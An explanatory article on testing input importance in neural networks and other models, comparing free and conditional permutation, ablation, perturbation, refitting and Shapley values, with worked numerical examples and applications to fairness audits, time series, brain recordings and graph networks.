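# Permutation, ablation and perturbation as tests of input importance in neural networks

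## What it means to test an input's importance

A neural network computes a prediction from a set of numbers, using constants that training has adjusted to fit examples. There can be billions of these constants, and reading them rarely shows which parts of the input matter to the prediction. To test the importance of one part of the input, the tester alters it, runs the network again, and measures how the prediction or its accuracy changes.

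An input, or feature, is any part of what the model receives that a tester can change separately, such as a column in a table, a word, a region of an image, or a whole image. Testers intervene on it in three basic ways. A permutation test shuffles the input's values across examples, so that each example gets another example's value. (Statisticians use the same name for a different, older procedure that compares groups.) Ablation removes the input. Perturbation keeps the input but changes it, usually slightly.

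### Three tests on one small model

After training, the constants stay fixed, and the network is a function that takes inputs x₁, x₂, … and returns an output f(x₁, x₂, …). A loss function measures the gap between that output and the correct answer as a number that is never negative and is larger for worse predictions. The usual loss for predicting quantities is the squared error. For classification, it can be as simple as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Testers average the loss over held-out data, which are examples not used in training, because a network can fit its training examples closely and still predict new ones badly.

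Suppose that a shop has a network that predicts its electricity use for a day, in kilowatt-hours, from two inputs: the hours it is open, and the number of degrees by which the outdoor temperature exceeds 20 °C. The network is as small as networks get, a single unit that computes 3 × hours + 2 × degrees. Four held-out days look like this:

| Day | Hours open | Degrees above 20 °C | Predicted | Actual |
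|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 11 | 0 | 33 | 34 |
| Tuesday | 9 | 4 | 35 | 34 |
| Wednesday | 9 | 8 | 43 | 44 |
| Thursday | 11 | 12 | 57 | 56 |

Every prediction is off by 1, so the average squared error is 1.

Suppose we shuffle the hours by swapping Monday's value with Wednesday's and Tuesday's with Thursday's, leaving everything else in place. Monday's prediction falls from 33 to 27, Tuesday's rises from 35 to 41, and the average squared error over the four days increases to 37. Swapping the degrees the same way instead raises the error to 257.

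Removing an input also requires choosing a number to replace it, because this network cannot run on a single input. If the replacement is zero, removing the hours gives an error of 910, and removing the degrees gives an error of 217.

For the small change, adding 0.1 to the hours on every day raises each prediction by 0.3 and the error from 1 to 1.09. Adding 0.1 to the degrees instead raises each prediction by 0.2 and the error from 1 to 1.04.

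| Intervention | Error after changing hours | Error after changing degrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Shuffle across days | 37 | 257 |
| Remove (replace with 0) | 910 | 217 |
| Add 0.1 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

Shuffling ranks the temperature far ahead of the opening hours. Removing an input by setting it to zero ranks the hours far ahead, and making a small change ranks them narrowly ahead. The rankings differ because each test measures something different. Shuffling does more damage the more an input varies from day to day, and the hours hardly vary. Setting an input to zero does more damage the further it normally lies from zero, and the hours lie far from zero. If they are replaced with their average, 10, instead of zero, the error is 10 instead of 910. The effect of a small change depends only on the multipliers, 3 for the hours and 2 for the temperature, and even that comparison is shaky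 because a tenth of an hour and a tenth of a degree are amounts of different things.

The disagreement also occurs in real networks. In *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify three-dimensional mathematical spaces from long series of integers. One task was to pick out the integral homology spheres, which are defined by a single condition, that the determinant of a matrix describing the space is 1 or −1. To find out what drove the classifier, they trained a second network to reproduce its outputs from ten candidate quantities and scored those quantities in several ways. On the full dataset, a score based on gradients (the rate at which the output changes for an infinitesimal change in an input) ranked the determinant first. When the quantities were scored by shuffling, the top three were instead the spread, the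 largest and the smallest of the matrix's eigenvalues, whose product is the determinant.

Somebody who ran only the gradient test would conclude that the classifier had found the textbook definition, but with only the shuffle they would conclude that it relied on a correlate. Both rankings describe the second network, though, so they apply to the classifier only as far as the second network imitates it well. The imitation was poor enough on one part of the data that Robinson and colleagues called the rankings only suggestive.

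### Moving the output and improving the accuracy

The numbers in the shop example all measure error. A tester can also measure how much the output changes, and an input can change the output a lot without improving accuracy.

Suppose the shop's network has a third input, which is +1 if the first receipt of the day has an odd number and −1 if it has an even one. Receipt numbers are unrelated to electricity use, but by chance they correlated with it in the training data, and training gave the input a multiplier of 1. If the number is odd on Monday and Tuesday and even on Wednesday and Thursday, the predictions become 34, 36, 42 and 56, and the average squared error is 2. Shuffling the receipt input with the same swap as before changes every prediction by 2 kilowatt-hours, so the network uses the input every day, but the error is still exactly 2. Removing the input by setting it to zero lowers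 the error to 1, so the network would predict better without it.

Which measurement to take depends on the purpose of the test. A test of whether a lending model responds to an applicant's postcode should measure how much the output changes, whether or not the postcode helps accuracy. Error is the relevant measure when deciding whether an expensive sensor is worth keeping. Measuring error requires the correct answers, but changes in output can be measured on unlabelled data.

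Reliance is how much a given trained model's output or accuracy depends on an input. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines it for accuracy as the expected loss with the input scrambled divided by the expected loss with the input intact. A value of 1 means that scrambling the input leaves the expected loss unchanged, as with a receipt number that the model ignores. A value of 2 means that the loss doubles. Values below 1 are possible, for example when a model treats an input as rising with the target although the two move in opposite directions. The paper uses "reliance" rather than "importance" because statisticians also use "variable importance" for claims about how the variables themselves are related. The ratio describes only one particular model, and another network with the same accuracy may rely on quite different inputs.

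### One prediction or the whole dataset

Removing the temperature from the shop's network by setting it to 20 degrees does not change Monday's prediction, because Monday's temperature was 20 degrees. The same removal lowers Thursday's prediction by 24 kilowatt-hours. Both results are correct, and both differ from the four-day average change of 12 kilowatt-hours.

An attribution is a score for each input that measures how much it contributed to one prediction. The simplest way to compute attributions is to remove each input in turn and record the drop in the output. For Thursday's prediction, this gives the hours a score of 33 and the temperature a score of 24. Researchers call such explanations local and measurements over a whole dataset global. Averaging local scores is a poor way to measure global importance if their signs differ, because they can cancel out. The receipt number adds 1 to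 two of the predictions and subtracts 1 from the other two, so its average contribution is zero even though it changes all four.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 published methods by how they remove an input, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they summarise each input's influence. Under this scheme, a permutation test is closely related to covering part of a photograph with a grey patch, since both remove one input at a time. The permutation test draws the replacement from other examples and tracks the loss over a dataset, while the patch is a fixed replacement and the tester tracks a single prediction. Much of the apparent variety among methods comes from these few choices, and a report that gives an importance score without stating them omits most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

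### Unfamiliar inputs, and causes in the world

The error of 910 in the shop example came from setting the opening hours to zero. If the training data contained only days of about nine to eleven hours, that input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained. A value of zero for degrees above 20 °C is ordinary by comparison, since Monday had that value. A single unit multiplies the hours by the same weight whatever their value, so its output at zero hours is predictable. A large network's output may not be, because no training example constrained it for such inputs.

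An input can be out of distribution even when each of its parts is normal. If the shop stayed open late only in hot weather, shuffling its hours would produce cool days with late closing, which never occur. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) lists this among the field's open problems. Shuffling breaks the relationship between related inputs, so the model has to process combinations that were absent from its training data and will probably never occur in use. The resulting error reflects both the loss of information and the unfamiliarity of the input.

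A model's reliance on an input also does not establish that the input causes the outcome. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts tomorrow's weather from whether the ground is wet, with no measurement of today's weather. Wet ground carries information about today's weather, which influences tomorrow's. Shuffling the wet-ground input would therefore raise the error, and the tester would be right to report that the model relies on it, even though wetting the ground would not make it rain.

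A model's failure to rely on an input also doesn't show that the input has no causal effect. The model may ignore a real cause because it never varied in the data, or because another input already carried the same information. Fisher and colleagues derived a formula that relates a model's reliance on a two-valued input to that input's causal effects. But Molnar and colleagues still considered it unsettled when importance can be interpreted causally, and a tester who has only a model and a dataset should assume that it can't.

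### Origins

Ecologists were among the early users of these tests because they had adopted small neural networks for prediction and then wanted to know how the networks related to the ecology of rivers and fish. Lek, Belaud and colleagues (1996) used a network to predict trout abundance from eight features of a stream. They gave it invented combinations of those features and found that its responses were similar to field observations, with elevation as the main factor. Other groups in the late 1990s added noise to one input at a time.

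In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven techniques in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, using a network that predicted the density of trout nests. They preferred partial derivatives, which measure the effect of very small changes. They judged that perturbation ranked the inputs well but gave unstable results. However, they could not check any of the rankings against the inputs' true importance, which is unknown in a real stream.

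Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, simulated data with relationships they had set themselves, so they knew each input's true importance. The most accurate method never alters an input. It combines the network's connection weights, from input to hidden layer and from hidden layer to output, and its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 with the true ones. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. This result is troubling for anyone who tests a network from the outside, but it comes from networks with few enough layers for a simple combination of weights to be informative. The method does not carry over directly to a network with dozens of layers, and it requires access to the weights.

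Shuffling became popular through a different kind of model, the random forest. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) describes a classifier made of many decision trees that vote, each grown on a random sample of the training data. Every tree therefore has some examples that it never used. Breiman shuffled one variable among those examples, ran them down the tree, and recorded how much the misclassification rate of the whole forest rose. He called the approach "only a beginning". In one test, he predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. He then reran the forest with that issue alone and got an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

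In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. Their method became the model for later work on images. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. They also examined the strongest responses in the network's top convolutional layer, which did not always come from the part of the image that most affected the output. In a photograph of a car, the strongest internal response was to lettering on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. The strongest internal response is therefore an unreliable guide to what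 a network's answer depends on, whereas covering parts of the input tests this directly.

All these tests remain appealing because they require only a model's inputs and outputs. The same shuffle works on a random forest and a deep network, so a tester can compare the two without retraining them or understanding their architecture. But the tester must be able to submit altered inputs, which is not always possible. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how far COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, relied on race and sex. They had its scores for real people but could not run it on altered records. Instead, they studied a class of substitute models that predicted the scores about equally well, and calculated the range of reliance on race and sex within that class. They concluded that race and sex were probably not the dominant factors, assuming that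 at least one accurate substitute relied on those inputs as much as COMPAS did.

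## Four questions a test can answer

Fisher and colleagues asked how much COMPAS relied on race. They could also have asked whether race helps to predict reoffending once a defendant's age and criminal history are known. A model can rely on race even if race adds nothing to that prediction, or ignore it when it would help, yet people use the word "importance" for both reliance and predictive value. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish four ways an input can be irrelevant. The model's output might never depend on it, it might contain no information about the target, leaving it out might not reduce accuracy, or changing it in the world might have no effect. They warn against substituting one method for another unless both concern the same kind of irrelevance.

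People who test a trained network usually want to know one of four things. Does the model rely on the input? Does the input carry unique information, meaning information about the target that the other inputs lack? How fast does the output change as the input changes? Are the direction and size of that response correct?

An ordinary permutation test measures reliance, which is a property of the model. We can call this test "free shuffling" because the shuffle doesn't preserve the relationships between inputs.

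An input's unique information, meaning what it adds to the other inputs for predicting the target, is a property of the data. It can be tested by conditional permutation, which shuffles the input while preserving its relation to the other inputs, or by refitting, which trains a new model without the input and compares the errors. Neither test measures how much information an input provides on its own. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers, who may want to know which are associated with a disease at all, which are strictly necessary for the best prediction, and whether a particular set of other biomarkers could replace one of them. The answers can differ completely. If a target is 1 exactly when two independent coin flips differ, neither flip helps predict the target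 on its own, but predicting it requires both.

A tester can measure how fast the output responds to an input by changing the input slightly or by computing a gradient. Both methods estimate the model's slope near one point, which can be zero even if the model uses the input. For example, if a model's output jumps when the temperature crosses 30 degrees and is flat elsewhere, its slope at 20 degrees is zero. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* that slopes can be low at every observed example if none lies close to such a threshold.

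Checking whether a model's response to an input is correct requires evidence from outside the model, such as a physical law or an experiment. The shop's network adds 3 kilowatt-hours to its prediction for each extra opening hour. Shuffling cannot show whether 3 is correct, but a meter on the lights and refrigerators could.

### One input, several correct answers

A small example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a target y equals x₁ + x₂ plus random noise unrelated to either input. The inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The model has learned the true coefficients, so it computes x₁ + x₂, and its average squared error equals the variance of the noise.

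Free shuffling replaces x₁ with another example's value, x₁′. The prediction is then wrong by x₁ − x₁′, in addition to the noise. In a large dataset, x₁′ is unrelated to x₁ and has the same variance of 1, so the difference has a variance of 2 and the error rises by 2.

Conditional permutation shuffles only the part of x₁ that x₂ doesn't predict. The best guess of x₁ from x₂ is 0.9x₂. The remainder, r = x₁ − 0.9x₂, is unrelated to x₂ and has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The tester keeps 0.9x₂ and replaces r with a shuffled value r′, so the prediction is wrong by r − r′ and the error rises by 2 × 0.19 = 0.38.

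Refitting trains a new model on x₂ alone. The best estimate of x₁ from x₂ is 0.9x₂, so the new model's best prediction of y is 1.9x₂. This prediction omits only r, so the error rises by 0.19.

The slope is 1 throughout. Adding 0.1 to x₁ raises the output by 0.1, whatever the correlation between the inputs. Repeating the calculation for other correlations gives the following results:

| Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | Slope for x₁ | Rise in error, free shuffling | Rise in error, conditional permutation | Rise in error, refitting without x₁ |
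|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Free shuffling gives the same result throughout because the model's formula stays the same. The values in the next two columns shrink because x₂ increasingly provides the same information as x₁. x₁ can still be informative when those values are small. At a correlation of 0.9, a model trained on x₁ alone would explain 95% of the non-noise variance in y.

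Conditional permutation gives twice the result of refitting because the wrong value it inserts adds its own variance to the error, whereas the refitted model gives the best prediction available from the other inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that the factor of 2 also holds for nonlinear models. For squared error and a model that predicts perfectly, conditional permutation always gives twice the "total index", an older measure of the variance that remains in the output when every other input is fixed. In the example, the total index of x₁ is 0.19.

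Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, free shuffling raises the average error by twice the squared coefficient times the variance of the input. Doubling either the coefficient or the input's standard deviation quadruples the score. The formula is exact only for linear models.

### Reliance without information, and the wrong sign

Two models can make identical predictions on every real example and still differ in how much they rely on each input. Suppose a dataset contains the same column twice and the target equals that column. One model averages the two copies, and another reads only the second. If the column has a variance of 1, shuffling the first copy raises the averaging model's error by 0.5 and leaves the other model's error at zero. Conditional permutation and refitting give zero for both models, because each copy determines the other. Raskutti and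 colleagues use these two models to show that it is impossible to tell from the data alone which copy a model uses.

A model can even rely on an input that has nothing to do with the target. Ewald and colleagues construct a case with two identical inputs, both unrelated to the target, and a model that subtracts one from the other. On unshuffled data its output is always zero, which is the best available prediction, and its error is 1. Shuffling one input breaks the cancellation and raises the error to 3. They found a similar effect in a linear model trained on simulated data. Two nearly identical inputs had no bearing on the target, but the fitted model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, and shuffling made both look relevant. The same test missed an input that carried information about the target, presumably because the model relied mostly on a close copy of it.

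A rise in error under a correctly executed conditional permutation is evidence that the input carries unique information, even if the model is poor. The absence of a rise is weaker evidence that it carries none, because the model may have failed to learn what the input offers, or its loss function may not have rewarded learning it. Ewald and colleagues give the example of an input that affects the target's spread but not its average, so the best model under squared error ignores it.

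The result of removing an input and refitting depends on the kind of model. Raskutti and colleagues consider a target equal to the square of x₁, with both x₁ and its square available as inputs. The squared column adds no information beyond x₁, but removing it raises the error of a linear model, which cannot compute a square, though not that of a sufficiently flexible network.

None of these tests detects a response in the wrong direction. Suppose that training on the earlier data, with its correlation of 0.9, had produced the model 2.8x₂ − x₁. Its output falls when x₁ rises, but it should rise. The mistake reduces accuracy only a little because the inputs nearly always move together. The average squared error is 0.76 above the noise, and the variance to be explained is 3.8, so the model still explains 80% of it. Shuffling x₁ changes the output by a mean square of 2, the same as in the correct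 model. To find the fault, somebody has to check the sign of the slope and know what it should be.

The reference must also specify what stays fixed. When two examples differ by 1 in x₁, their y values differ by 1.9 on average, because x₂ tends to differ by 0.9 as well. A tester who read 1.9 off a scatter plot and compared it with the model's slope of 1 would reject a correct model.

### Shuffling inputs together

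A tester can also shuffle x₁ and x₂ as a pair, so that each example receives both values from one other example. The prediction becomes x₁′ + x₂′, which is wrong by the difference between two unrelated sums. Each sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, so the error rises by 2 × 3.8 = 7.6.

Shuffling the inputs separately gave 2 each, a total of 4. The other 3.6 arises because the two mistakes tend to go in the same direction. If both shuffled values are too low by 1, the prediction is too low by 2 and the squared error is 4, whereas two separate mistakes of 1 would have squared errors adding up to 2.

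The discrepancy is larger for tests of unique information. Refitting without x₁ raises the loss by 0.19, and so does refitting without x₂. Refitting without both raises it by 3.8, ten times the sum of the separate increases, because each input can substitute for the other when only one is removed. Someone who tested the inputs one at a time and deleted both because each increase was small would lose all the model's predictive information.

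A joint result can also be smaller than the sum of the separate ones. If the correlation were −0.9, the inputs would largely cancel each other out, and shuffling them as a pair would raise the error by only 0.4. In the coin-flip example, shuffling one input makes a perfect model wrong half the time, and shuffling both doesn't increase the error further.

Single-input scores therefore cannot replace a joint test. Hooker and Mentch thought the most reliable check they knew for this problem was to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and then retrain the model. Testing every pair is rarely practical, since a model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs. Grouping inputs by meaning usually makes more sense. A group might be the columns that encode one category, the pixels of one region, or repeated measurements of the same quantity.

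A permutation test should shuffle the members of a group together. Shuffling x₁ and x₂ independently gives 5.8 instead of 7.6 and produces pairs of values that contradict each other. Shuffling them together preserves their relation, but it still breaks any relation between the group and the inputs outside it.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have disputed which of these answers should be called "importance", mostly in connection with Shapley values. A Shapley value, an attribution method from game theory, is an input's average effect on the expected output when a prediction's inputs are revealed one at a time, in every possible order. At each step, the expected output is computed by averaging over either all the values that the hidden inputs take in the data or only those that are plausible given the inputs already revealed.

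Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for averaging over all the data. Their example is a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always have the same value. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above its average. Averaging over plausible values gives each input half the credit, 0.25, because revealing x₂ also reveals x₁. Averaging over all the data gives x₁ the full 0.5 and x₂ 0.

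Their general argument treats the inputs as causes of the output within a technical system. Setting an input to a new value is an intervention on the computer that leaves the other inputs alone, so the tester needs no theory of how the corresponding things influence each other in the world. This reasoning is sound for questions about the model. Their experiments add less support than they seem to. For linear models, they compared both kinds of Shapley value with a known answer, the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, and averaging over all the data came closer. But by treating that answer as correct, they already assumed that importance means reliance.

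Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of Shapley value, and set the top-ranked inputs to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking that is true to the model. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs to hear about inputs that the bank's model uses.

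An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, has an equally good reason to choose a method that is true to the model. Suppose the model ignores ethnicity but uses income, and the two are correlated. A method that spreads importance among correlated inputs would give ethnicity a score above zero, and the lender could rightly object that changing an applicant's ethnicity never changes the decision.

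The auditor also needs to check whether other inputs stand in for the protected attribute. If x₁ in the worked example is the protected attribute, a lender can delete it and use 1.9x₂. The new model cannot respond to x₁, but its predictions still have a correlation of 0.9 with it. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained on health survey data to predict death within five years. The model did not receive body mass index, but the Shapley values that are true to the data still credited body mass index because it was correlated with the other inputs. They suggest using this to detect bias, but note that a plain correlation analysis can also find such substitutes. Raskutti and colleagues show that fairness criteria also differ in whether they concern the model's use of the protected attribute or the statistical dependence of its predictions on that attribute. Demographic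 parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, so a model can violate it without ever receiving that attribute.

Scientists who want to know what predicts a disease have the strongest reason to use importance scores that are true to the data, because they use the model only to learn about the disease. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Shapley values that are true to the data recovered more of the 40 genes than those true to the model, because they also credited informative genes that the lasso had left out.

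Shapley values that are true to the data in this sense still don't measure unique information. If two columns are identical, these Shapley values split the credit between them, while conditional permutation gives both zero. A scientist choosing genes for further study may want the shared credit, but a clinic deciding whether it can drop an expensive blood test needs the unique information. Neither measure establishes that a gene causes the disease. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes adding knowledge of how the inputs cause one another, and its scores match one side's or the other's depending on that causal structure.

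Chen and colleagues are right that no single choice suits both the auditor and the scientist, but each still faces practical difficulties. The auditor's test feeds the model combinations of inputs that may never occur. Borgonovo and colleagues consider free shuffling flawed for this reason and recommend restricted alternatives, including a form of conditional permutation, which they say measures unique information. An auditor who adopted it to avoid unrealistic inputs would therefore also be answering a different question. In the worked example, switching would lower the result from 2 to 0.38 with no change in the model.

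The scientist must estimate how the inputs depend on one another, which is hard and can be slow. For the leukaemia data, the calculation took six hours on a laptop. Chen and colleagues got similar results in seconds by replacing the lasso with a linear model that spreads its coefficients across correlated genes, then applying the method that is true to the model.

The following table matches each question to a test, with the results for x₁ at a correlation of 0.9:

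| Question | Test | Result for x₁ | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this model rely on the input? | Shuffle the input freely; measure the change in output, or in error if accuracy matters | Error rises by 2 | The model may receive impossible combinations |
| Does the input carry unique information? | Conditional permutation, or refitting without the input | Error rises by 0.38, or by 0.19 | A poor or rigid model can give the wrong answer |
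| How fast does the output move? | Change the input slightly, or compute the gradient | Slope of 1 | The slope depends on the units and may differ elsewhere |
| Is the response right? | Change the input by a known amount and compare the response with an outside reference | Slope matches the true coefficient of 1 | The reference must hold the same inputs fixed |

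## The permutation test, step by step

To measure how much a trained model relies on one input, a tester follows six steps:

1. Choose a dataset and a metric, such as the average squared error.
2. Run the model on the data and record the metric. This value is the baseline.
3. Shuffle one input's values across the examples, leaving the other inputs and the correct answers in place.
4. Run the model again and record the new value of the metric.
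5. Subtract the baseline from it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new random shuffles, then report the mean and the spread of the differences.

The tester restores the input's original order before shuffling the next one. Each shuffle requires only one pass over the data, so testing 50 inputs with 30 shuffles each takes 1,500 passes, plus one for the baseline.

### Four rows by hand

Suppose the target is y = 2x, the data are x = 1, 2, 3, 4, and the model has learned the rule perfectly. The correct answers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the baseline error is zero. Here are three of the possible shuffles:

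| Shuffle | x after shuffling | Predictions | Squared errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 4, 2, 6, 8 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Move every value up one place | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 4, 6, 8, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 36 | 12 |
| Reverse the order | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 36, 4, 4, 36 | 20 |

Four values have 24 possible orders, including the original one. The average error over all 24 is 10, but a single shuffle can give an error anywhere from 0 to 20. The standard deviation is 5.8, so the mean of five random shuffles is typically off by about 2.6, and the mean of 30 by about 1. Larger datasets need fewer repeats because each shuffle already averages over many rows. Debian's packaged copy of *_permutation_importance.py*, from the Python library scikit-learn, defaults to five repeats, which is too few for a small test set.

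The spread across shuffles measures only the variation due to random shuffling. If the fourth example had been x = 10 instead of x = 4, the average over all orders would have been 100 instead of 10, and the tester could not discover this by repeating the shuffle on the original four rows. To find out how much the score depends on the choice of test examples, the tester has to resample the examples.

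### Averaging over all pairs

A random shuffle of four rows gives each row a one-in-four chance of getting its own value back, which adds no error. The quantity of interest is the error when the value comes from an unrelated example, so these cases pull the average down. Fisher and colleagues exclude them by averaging over all pairs of different examples:

ê_switch = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ L(yⱼ, f(x₁ᵢ, x₂ⱼ))

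Here n is the number of examples, L is the loss, x₁ is the input under test and x₂ is all the other inputs. Example j keeps its own answer and other inputs, but takes x₁ from example i. The four rows form 12 such pairs. In six of them the two x₁ values differ by 1, which gives a squared error of 4. In four they differ by 2, which gives 16, and in two they differ by 3, which gives 36. The average error is (24 + 64 + 72) / 12 = 13.3.

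Fisher and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased for a model fixed in advance, meaning that over many random samples it averages out to the true expected loss. Averaging over every possible shuffle, but discarding each row that kept its own value, gives the same number. With n rows, discarding those rows multiplies the rise in error by n/(n − 1), which adds a third with four rows but only 0.1% with 1,000.

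The number of predictions grows quickly, and 10,000 examples require almost 100 million. Fisher and colleagues offer a version that needs fewer predictions, which splits the data in half and exchanges the input's values between the halves. With the four rows in their original order, 1 changes places with 3 and 2 with 4, and the error is 16. The other two pairings give 4 and 20, and the three results average 13.3. The tester should shuffle the rows before splitting them, because in a sorted dataset the halves always exchange low values for high ones.

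### Data, metric and comparison

Held-out data suit most purposes. *permutation importance.rst*, a manual page for the Python model-inspection library ELI5, says the shuffle can also be done on the training data, but the result then doesn't show which inputs matter for generalization, meaning accuracy on new examples. Suppose a hospital's network has memorised its training patients by their ID numbers. Shuffling the IDs in the training data would raise the error sharply. Shuffling the IDs of new patients should leave the error about the same, because those IDs never helped the network. Both results are correct, and the first is useful to someone who suspects memorisation.

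Fisher and colleagues proved that a tester can estimate reliance from the training data if the sample is large enough relative to the complexity of the model class. This result doesn't help much with a large network, which is flexible enough to fit a lot of noise.

The metric should measure the kind of damage that matters. Suppose a shuffle lowers the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6. Accuracy doesn't change, because that label still has the highest probability, but the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Accuracy is the right choice if only the final label matters, and log loss is better if somebody acts on the probabilities. Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2026), in *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a tester can replace accuracy with any quality the inputs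 should contribute to, such as fairness.

Step 5 subtracts the baseline, whereas Fisher and colleagues' measure of reliance divides by it. They prefer the ratio because it has no units, which allows comparisons between problems whose targets have different scales. But the ratio is sensitive to the baseline. If shuffling adds 4 to the error of two models whose baselines are 1 and 4, their ratios are 5 and 2. The ratio is undefined for the perfect four-row model, whose baseline is zero. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is more stable when the baseline error is small, and suggest dividing it by the variance of the target to make it easier to interpret. In the four-row example that gives 10 / 5 = 2. Testers should report the baseline with either form.

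The result exceeds 1, as if the model had lost more than all of its accuracy, because the inserted wrong values add their own variance to the error. Scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* shows the effect on real diabetes data. The model's baseline R² was 0.356, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Over 30 shuffles, R² fell by an average of 0.204 for a blood measurement, 0.176 for body mass index, 0.088 for blood pressure and 0.056 for sex. These drops add up to 0.524, which is more than the baseline, so they can't be read as shares of the model's performance.

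If the tester has grouped several columns into one input, step 3 should move them together. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* describes shuffling the columns of a categorical factor this way. In two of its experiments, the researchers fitted a linear model to data from 80% of the participants and ran 30 shuffles on data from the other 20%, rotating through five such splits. Dividing the data by participant is sensible because one person's responses tend to be similar, and dividing the rows at random would put the same people on both sides.

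### Time series, brain recordings, graphs and images

Shuffling values across rows works well when the rows are separate cases, such as patients or loan applications. When the data have an internal order or connections, the tester must decide whether to break them.

Suppose a network forecasts electricity use from the previous 24 hourly temperatures. These 24 columns form one curve, and shuffling each column separately would create days that jump from 3 °C to 28 °C and back within hours. Shuffling whole curves avoids this. If the network makes a forecast every hour, the curves overlap, and each temperature appears in 24 of them. It is then simpler to cut the original series into blocks, shuffle the blocks, and rebuild the curves from the result. With week-long blocks, 23 of every 168 curves will contain an artificial jump where two blocks join. Longer blocks reduce that fraction but leave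 fewer blocks to shuffle.

The time between the original values and their replacements also matters. Today's temperatures resemble yesterday's, so shifting the series by one day barely changes the network's input, and temperature looks unimportant. Replacements from distant dates avoid this, but they can pair July temperatures with a January date, which is one form of the problem with correlated inputs.

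In *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, Csaky (2023) trained models to tell which of 118 images a person was looking at from magnetic fields recorded around the head. Models that used the whole recording were generally more accurate than models that used a short window, but a whole-recording model doesn't directly show when the useful signal occurred. Csaky recovered the timing by shuffling one window at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell. To map the useful signal in space, he shuffled the three sensors at each location together. To map it in time and space together, he used blocks of four neighbouring channels and 100 milliseconds, and shuffled each block ten times.

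The block size is a compromise. Neighbouring sensors pick up much the same signal, so shuffling only one may have little effect even if the model uses signals from that part of the head. Shuffling a large block gives a clear effect but a coarse map. Csaky also shuffled individual frequencies. The recording has no column for each frequency, so this test has to split each signal into its frequencies, shuffle one component, and recombine them.

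Navarro and colleagues applied the test to graph neural networks, which classify each node in a graph using its own features and those of the nodes linked to it. In one of their datasets, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations, the features describe the words in each paper, and the task is to predict the paper's topic. They shuffled one feature across all the nodes, left the links alone, and averaged the drop in validation accuracy over several shuffles. This breaks the feature's relation to the topics, to the other features, and to the links. A paper now has the wrong value for that word, and so do the papers it cites. The score therefore combines the model's use of a node's own value with its use of the neighbours' values, and this shuffle alone cannot separate the two.

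The links can also make every feature look dispensable. Navarro and colleagues' network predicted the categories of Amazon products using the words in reviews and a graph linking products that customers often bought together. Its accuracy was 94.0% with the words and 89.9% with random noise in their place.

They also compared shuffling with setting the feature to zero and with replacing it with random noise of the same mean and variance. Only shuffling preserves the full distribution of the feature's values. They ranked the features of one citation graph by each method, kept the top 2%, and retrained. Accuracy was 79.2% with the features chosen by shuffling, 78.9% by noise and 76.1% by zeros. The gap between shuffling and noise is well within the variation between runs. Shuffling also did best on three graphs of university web pages, where linked pages often belong to different categories.

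One way to shuffle images is to exchange a region, say the upper left quarter, between them. The new content is realistic, but the exchange leaves visible seams. This method makes sense for chest X-rays, where the same region shows roughly the same part of the body. In holiday photographs, the upper left quarter might contain sky, a face or a lamp, so the score would reflect the importance of a position in the frame rather than of any particular object.

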